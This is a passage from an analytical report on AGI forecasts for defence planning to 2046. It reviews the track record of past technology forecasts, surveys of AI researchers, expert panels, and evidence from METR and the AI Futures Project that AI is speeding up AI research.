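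One set of forecasts from 1967 was also more accurate for information technology than for other fields. That year, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications correct. Albright explains that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. This approach is less useful for AGI because there is no agreed way to measure how far away it is.

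### O'Hanlon marks his own work

O'Hanlon supplied 33 of the forecasts in Kott and Perconti's collection, more than anyone else, and has also reviewed the predictions in his own book. In 2000 he graded how far he expected each of 29 military technologies to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously couldn't even attempt. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) kept 19 of the grades, lowered seven and raised three. He concludes that his cautious view of military change was broadly right.

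| Grade O'Hanlon gave in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19 technologies) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8 technologies) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2 technologies) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon's successes were nearly all predictions that little would change. Of the eight technologies he expected to advance quickly, seven, including chemical sensors and laser communications, advanced less than he expected, and robotics advanced more. A forecast of "moderate" change for every technology would have been right 24 times out of 29, five more than O'Hanlon's. But it would have been useless, because it would have missed computers, robotics and every other technology that changed a great deal.

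O'Hanlon acknowledges two failures. He looked at technologies one at a time, so he underestimated how much drones and other robots would benefit from smaller computers, and how urgently armed forces would want such machines because of the wars after 2001. He was right that computers would improve enormously, but did not foresee how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. It was missing from his list because it was a side effect of two technologies he had graded correctly.

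### Have AI forecasts been too slow?

Fye and colleagues found that, across technology as a whole, forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. Recent AI forecasts have been less balanced. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest behind. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

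Todd's forecasts were too slow as well, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The largest error concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the proof, and a computer had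 checked it.

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. The pace had picked up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd had also not realised that, on the curve these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd's case has limits, since eighteen months is a short test of judgement about twenty years. The scores on mathematics, programming and revenue all rose with the same general progress, so misjudging them amounts to fewer separate mistakes than it seems. Todd also had an interest in showing that a controversial article had, if anything, been too cautious.

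In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about risks to humanity and related technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled so far. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four AI tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. Forecasts about climate technology were too optimistic. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Participants underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in industrial plant, which is a reason not to apply a correction learned from AI to hardware.

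The best-known long-range forecast of AGI cannot be checked yet, because AGI has not arrived. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need and when developers could afford it, and forecast a date centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now says that was about twenty years too late, but only compared with what people currently expect.

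### AI forecasts that came too early

Forecasts of AGI have been too optimistic before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That ability would be very close to AGI, and no machine had it by 1985.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The site marks as misses Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts are too few to give a meaningful percentage. The site also deliberately picks those that attract the most attention, which tend to be bold, so its list will contain more forecasts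 that were too early than a fair sample would.

The remaining miss is the most useful to a planner because the forecaster has explained it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton gave two reasons for the miss. Faster and cheaper reading led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed the staff. He had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. He now says that AI is replacing radiologists' work of reading scans, and that regulators have approved about a hundred systems for it. He was partly right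 about what AI could do but wrong about how it would affect the profession.

The difference between test scores and real work matters for current forecasts too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than two influential projections imply. One is the evaluation group METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by the time a person would need. The other is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. Naam finds that the gap between these projections and OpenAI's internal data widened between June and October 2026. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts and cites its publishers' estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it forecast. Naam and Todd could both be right, since AI does better on tests with clear answers than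 on messy work.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 participants who were unusually bullish about AI, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exact on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too high on a programming test (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). The participants also overestimated public concern about technology. People who follow AI closely can evidently predict test scores a year ahead quite well, but this doesn't show that they can forecast as far ahead as 2046.

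### Testing the Los Alamos examples

Generous and colleagues use past rates of progress to show how badly a careful analyst could have gone wrong. In their protein example, accuracy was 14% in 1994 and 32% in 2016. A straight line through those figures gains about 0.8 points a year and reaches 80% around 2075, while steady percentage growth reaches it around 2040. AlphaFold reached that level in 2020, so even the faster projection was about twenty years late. The example is a little unfair to an analyst working in 2010 or 2015, though, who would not have had the 2016 figure.

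The weather example is weaker. A 45,000-fold speed-up is between 15 and 16 doublings, which takes about 23 years if computing speed doubles every 18 months. The 2045 date depends on counting from 2022, when FourCastNet appeared. An analyst in 2010 would have arrived at 2033. The calculation also assumes that only faster hardware can speed up a forecast, an assumption no careful analyst would have made.

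Their third example is materials. At the traditional rate of about 2,500 new stable structures a year, finding nearly 400,000 would have taken 160 years, and AI did it almost at once. The arithmetic is right, but a program has only calculated that these structures are stable. Chemists still have to make each one before it can be used in armour or a missile, and forecasters tend to underestimate that kind of slow, physical work.

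Generous and colleagues also chose all three examples in hindsight. A fair test would start with a list of fields drawn up before anyone knew the results. O'Hanlon's list of 29 technologies comes fairly close to this. Over 18 years, three went further than he expected and seven fell short. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend did at least as well as the typical superforecaster or specialist, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend is therefore a reasonable default for most technologies, although it is occasionally very inaccurate.

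### Allowing for error in both directions

By the margin that Fye and colleagues used, a forecast for 2046 would count as correct if the event happened between 2040 and 2052. Only about one in seven of the forecasts they studied that looked more than ten years ahead came true within such a margin. The rest came true earlier or later, or had not come true. A plan that depends on an event happening within six years of a forecast date is therefore risky, whatever the technology.

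Planners have some reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast and organisations to adopt them later. The adjustment should be modest, because forecasters have been revising their AGI dates, and moving a revised date earlier again may correct the same mistake twice. Todd's forecasts became more accurate once Todd had corrected for the faster trend. The 2022 tournament also gives planners little help in choosing which expert to follow, since participants' accuracy on its short-term questions showed almost no relation to their views of long-term risks.

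Quantum computing needs separate treatment because building the machine is a physical engineering problem, and forecasts about physical technology have been less accurate. The mistakes in O'Hanlon's list were more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. However, estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break codes have shrunk, and mathematicians can reduce them further without building anything. A planner can therefore overestimate progress in the hardware while underestimating progress in the mathematics.

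Serious forecasts by well-informed people have still missed important developments. STAR 21's experts missed the impact of the internet, and O'Hanlon missed the vulnerability that came with better computers. Forces in 2046 will probably face a development that today's planners have similarly missed, and it may well come from a combination of technologies that they are assessing one at a time.

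## What do forecasts say about AGI before 2046?

Most published forecasts imply at least a one-in-three chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2046, and some imply that it is very likely. The forecasters include thousands of surveyed AI researchers, a standing panel of experts, users of a public forecasting website, and a small group that models AI progress. Their headline dates range from 2027 to 2098, largely because they are forecasting different things, from AI that can do AI research to machines that can do every job. Each date is usually a median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, but a planner needs to know the chance that AGI arrives before the planning window closes.

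### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when they expect machines to be able to do every task (HLMI in its strict sense) and, separately, every occupation.

| Year of survey | Replies | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
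| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a response rate of 21% for the 2016 survey. The 2022 date comes from AI Impacts' early account, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after it removed people invited by mistake.

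The forecast date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier in eight years. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Sarma and colleagues still use the 2047 figure in their review for RAND because it was the latest available when they published in April 2026. That figure puts HLMI a year after the planning window, while the newest survey puts it four years before the window closes.

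These surveys are better than most of their kind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace says the group writes to every author it can find at the chosen conferences, pays those who reply, and tells them only that the subject is the future of AI progress. It also tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer. Grace still says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. Only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The rest know a lot about building AI systems, but many may never have thought hard about when such machines would arrive.

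The sample probably leans towards later dates. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did and were less likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster change, are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on 25 interviews in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but their careers and often their finances benefit from rapid progress.

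The answers are also two years old. Todd's example of a forecast that was far too slow is that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize stature in about 2054. That forecast comes from a survey taken in the same month as the latest AI Impacts survey, and very probably from the same one. If so, the researchers who gave 2042 for HLMI were 28 years too late on a milestone that AI reached within two years. Proving theorems is a long way from doing every task, but it is hard to believe that they would still say 2042 if asked today.

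Two features of the questions may make HLMI look closer than respondents believe. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance will reach a certain level, and others for the chance by a certain year. Answers to the second wording imply later dates. A planner who wants to know the chance by 2046 needs answers to the second wording, but the published medians combine both. The forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also assume that science continues undisrupted. A defence ministry cannot assume this, because it has to plan for events such as a war that destroys chip factories.

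To get a single date from the answers, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability, then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve choices. AI Impacts averages the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2046 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%. The 50% date may therefore reflect firm disagreement among researchers more than shared uncertainty.

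The dates for automating every occupation are much harder to use. The latest is 56 years after the HLMI date, and according to Portfolio, the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large. The date for all occupations has also been erratic, moving 26 years further away between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI date moved two years closer.

### A panel with a demanding definition

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and repeats some questions in later rounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, whose results the institute published in June. The panel's median for AGI is 2050, as news reports and commentaries usually say, but that figure is subject to an important condition.

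The panel used a demanding definition of AGI. A system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition excludes physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to repair an engine.

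The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance of no agreement, the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if so, a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

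Under these rules, AGI could exist for some time before it counted. A system used only inside a company or intelligence agency would not qualify because nobody could buy it, and panellists would need time to examine a new system and agree on whether it qualified. If a planner defines arrival as the first working system anywhere, LEAP's dates are probably a few years late.

The panel's short-term forecasts also seem cautious about progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median year for reaching eight hours was 2030, and superforecasters gave 2028. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of tasks AI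 can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. If that pace applied here, AI would get from three hours to eight in about six months, so both forecasts look slow.

The experts' answers about AI's impact are difficult to reconcile with their answers about AGI. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and another 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. But their AGI answers imply only about a 22% chance that AGI will exist by 2040. Some of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, and AI could conceivably change the world that much without meeting such a strict test for AGI. Still, large effects normally come after the capability that causes them, so the panel may have been more cautious when asked about AGI by name.

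In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact. Both groups of panellists raised their ratings, and superforecasters, whom Todd found among the furthest behind, raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

### A forecasting website, a quick poll and "AGI 2027"

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a probability for a future event and later see how accurate it was, has separate questions for a "weak" and a "strong" version of AGI, each with its own list of tests that a system must pass. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even where the tests include robotics. They also report that the central estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from models based on trends in computing power fall in the 2030s.

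Metaculus users can revise their forecasts the day news breaks, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its last survey. But Metaculus users are self-selected, and people who choose to forecast AGI are more likely to find it plausible. Defining AGI by a list of tests also makes the question easy to settle but narrows it. A system could pass every test and still be unable to do most paid work, so the question could resolve years before AGI as defined in this report arrives. Nobody yet knows how accurate these forecasts are, because no major AGI question has resolved.

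Small polls give even earlier dates. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would by late 2031. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out cost and physical work, and "a wide range" is much less than every occupation.

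In the same poll, 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the researchers must therefore believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that AGI already exists or will within five years. Someone could reasonably hold both views, but together they don't support much confidence in the date. The poll's sample of 103 people is also too small to weigh against a survey of 1,580.

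The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether the prediction can be marked, points out that it has no definition and no calculation behind it. Benaich publicly marks the previous year's predictions, and of last year's ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. One of the wrong ones was that AI agents shopping on people's behalf would reach 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did start to shop but fell short of that figure, so readers learned that the change was real but still small. "AGI 2027" cannot be checked in this way, so it will not help to settle the disagreement at the end of 2027 between people who say that AGI has arrived and people who say that it is far off.

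The report does contain evidence of rapid progress. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of the company's model research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Concluding from this that AGI will arrive in 2027 requires a further argument, which the report does not make but the AI Futures Project has.

### A model of AI speeding up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slowed down. They also gave a 35–65%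 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecast starts from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR had reported five days earlier that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7.

The simpler way is to extend trends. Extending the trend in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027 for reaching the required human standard. Extending staff's estimates of how much more they get done with AI gives mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. A calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, gives July or December 2027,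 depending on the assumed level of automation a year ago. None of these four methods includes the possibility that further automation will speed up progress further, so if it does, all four dates are too late.

The more elaborate method uses the project's own model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues keep only the futures in which AI is speeding up research about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures is February 2027. The date moves later if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

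Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, so the February 2027 date comes from a small and unusual fraction of the futures that the model produced. Relying on that fraction is reasonable if the model was sound and an unlikely outcome occurred, but if the model was built wrongly, the fraction may be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues say that they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model failed.

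The methods are also less independent than they look, because most of them depend on information from a single company. Some of that information is staff's impressions of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues concede may be too optimistic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence in METR's study as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the number the forecast mainly depends on.

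The project revises its forecasts often. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, its director, brought forward his forecast for an AI that could take over all of a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November the whole group moved its forecast to 2027. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but dates that move by a year or more within months should not be treated as accurate to the nearest quarter.

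But most of these weaknesses matter little for a plan that runs to 2046. Even if the group were ten years too early about white-collar work, AGI would still arrive nine years before the plan ends.

### From a median to a chance by 2046

The probability curves behind median AGI forecasts are much flatter than a single date suggests. Planners who took a median of 2042 to mean that AGI falls inside the window, and a median of 2050 to mean that it falls outside, would plan on opposite assumptions because of two forecasts that are not very far apart.

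Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, the chance by the end of 2046 is about 48%. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, which puts the chance by 2046 at about 33% on the same assumption.

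The latest survey's median is 2042, which implies a chance above 50% by the end of 2046. Forecast curves like this usually rise more slowly after the median than before it. The LEAP curve rises by 25 points in the 15 years after its median, or about 1.7 points a year. Four years at that rate would add about seven points, for a chance of about 57% by that date.

If the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, LEAP's forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Linear interpolation puts the chance by 2046 at about 41%. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel ever agrees gives an overall chance of about 33%.

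| Forecast | Event | Published median | Chance by end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 survey | HLMI | 2061 | About 33% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | HLMI | 2047 | About 48% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | HLMI | 2042 | About 57% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Every occupation automated | 2116 | About 15% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if it happens | About 33% |
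| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2047, if it happens | About 38% |

The percentages in the last column are estimates based on straight lines, and using a smooth curve would shift them by a few points. The LEAP figure is also approximate because it multiplies one median answer by another. These approximations don't change the general picture. Moving the median from 2047 to 2042 adds only about nine points to the chance by 2046. Even the automation of every occupation, with a median of 2116, has about one chance in seven of happening by 2046, since respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2037.

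The table also gives some idea of the chances earlier in the window. On the 2023 curve, the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036, halfway through the window, is about 28%. LEAP's experts put the chance of their version of AGI at about 20% by 2039. Planners who prepared for AGI only in the final decade would be ignoring a risk that most planners would take seriously if it concerned an enemy missile.

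These numbers need several corrections before they can be applied to AGI as this report defines it. Doing most economically valuable work at human level is easier than doing every task or beating nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation, so AGI should be more likely by 2046 than either survey implies. The age of the answers is another reason to raise the estimate. The assumption of undisrupted science and the wording effect in the AI Impacts surveys are reasons to lower it, as is LEAP's exclusion of physical work, which makes its AGI easier in one respect. On balance, the corrections probably raise the chance. A planner who took AGI by 2046 to be about as likely as not, or somewhat more likely, would be well within the published evidence. Every group in the table gives it more than a remote chance.

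The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, while LEAP's experts give a similar event about a 20% chance by 2039. Recent forecasting records do not show which forecast to believe. Epoch AI analysed a survey of forecasts and found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates. Averaging the two forecasts would hide a disagreement that the next few years may well settle.

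### Automating AI research and automating all work

The 2027 and 2042 forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to write code, design experiments, run them and decide what to try next, all on a computer. Many experiments produce a measurable result within hours or days, so developers can train a system on large numbers of successes and failures. The company that builds the system is also its first user and needs no one else's permission to use it.

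Most other work lacks at least one of these advantages. A military lawyer may not find out for years whether their advice was sound, and an intelligence analyst may never find out. Nursing and vehicle repair are physical work, so a machine that does them needs a body that somebody has to build, maintain and pay for. Under the HLMI definition, machines must also be cheaper than people at all of this work. So someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and HLMI in 2042.

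Lifland and colleagues think that automated researchers would speed up AI research so much that AI able to do all white-collar work could follow within months, which is why their forecasts for the two are close together. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful of that kind of acceleration. Using a forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to estimate when AGI will arrive therefore requires an assumption about how fast the later steps would go.

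The order in which AI capabilities arrive would matter to armed forces. Automated AI research would first affect how quickly both sides' software improves. AI that could do all white-collar work would be able to handle intelligence analysis, planning, procurement and cyber operations. Only something close to HLMI would replace the sailors who fight fires below deck, so a navy could have far more analysts than it needs while still struggling to crew its ships.

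## What could bring AGI sooner or push it past 2046?

Forecasters who mean the same thing by AGI can still give dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues trace this to three questions: whether developers can reach AGI by building bigger versions of today's AI or need something new, how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research that improves it, and how quickly such a system would spread through the economy. The evidence from 2026 mostly favours earlier dates, but the most striking figure is internal to one company, and outsiders cannot check it.

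### Are today's methods enough?

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs containing billions of numbers that developers adjust by training them on text, images and code. The models improve with more computing power and data, and each doubling of the computing cuts their errors by about the same percentage. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Researchers who expect AGI by the early 2030s think that more computing power and data, with modest improvements in design, will be enough to reach it.

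Critics reply that making fewer errors on training data is far from being able to do any job. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that models trained to predict text have no working model of the physical world and cannot plan. By one estimate, language models will also use up the public supply of good text between 2026 and 2032. The most pessimistic critics add that current systems cannot invent the design that would replace them, so AGI has to wait for a human insight whose timing nobody can predict. LeCun is more optimistic, and said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. His most likely dates therefore fall well inside the planning window.

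Recent progress weakens the case that AGI is far off. METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

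In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of progress. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released its first in 2024. The acceleration therefore shows that developers can find a better way to train neural networks without replacing them, roughly as the more moderate critics expected, but it does not show that size alone is enough.

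The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found in September 2026 is evidence against the claim that such systems cannot produce new ideas, though it is unclear from a finished proof how much came from mathematicians' earlier work. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. Agents can therefore try many approaches and discard the failures, but a staff officer writing a campaign plan has no comparable way to check it.

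Sarma and colleagues think the best test will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score higher on existing benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the models will also handle kinds of problem that their training did not cover. Researchers still lack good tests of that ability.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the strongest evidence that AGI could arrive early. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

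METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

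METR found the cause of the acceleration harder to identify. It is confident that faster growth in training computing was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7, the factor Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet make important advances without them.

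The result depends considerably on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of its tests.

The other evidence that METR could publish is weaker. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement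 that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding so much evidence made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained of a lack of rigour or noted that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Spending can outpace abilities even if METR is right about training, because a company also needs chips for experiments and for running its AI assistants. If so, the speed-up would depend on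 whether the company could keep paying for chips.

If the doubling in pace is real and lasts, a milestone that was 16 years away at the old pace is now eight years away. That would move many forecasts for the 2040s into the 2030s. The step from benchmark scores to AGI is still large, and METR is unsure how its figure relates to ordinary work.

### Will the speed-up keep growing?

Some researchers expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each stage visible to outsiders. Others expect a feedback loop inside a few companies to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Still others think limits on hardware, data or ideas will hold progress back however much of the research AI does.

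Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large. A gain of 10% then brings a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total settles at 12.5%. If each improvement led to a slightly larger one, the gains would keep growing until they hit some other limit. METR has since published its assessment, which is a reason to think that the loop is stronger than Naam supposed, but does not show that it can sustain itself.

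METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing, data or methods that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The finding also covers only one year of the twenty-year window.

Narayanan, a computer scientist and a leading sceptic, objects that there are several steps between automating tasks and making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He worries that researchers using similar models will end up with similar ideas. METR's estimate partly addresses his objection because it tracks how good the models are rather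 than how much code staff write.

### Can AI invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole piece of AI research without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the task was to invent a way of improving a model after its main training. The yardstick was a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

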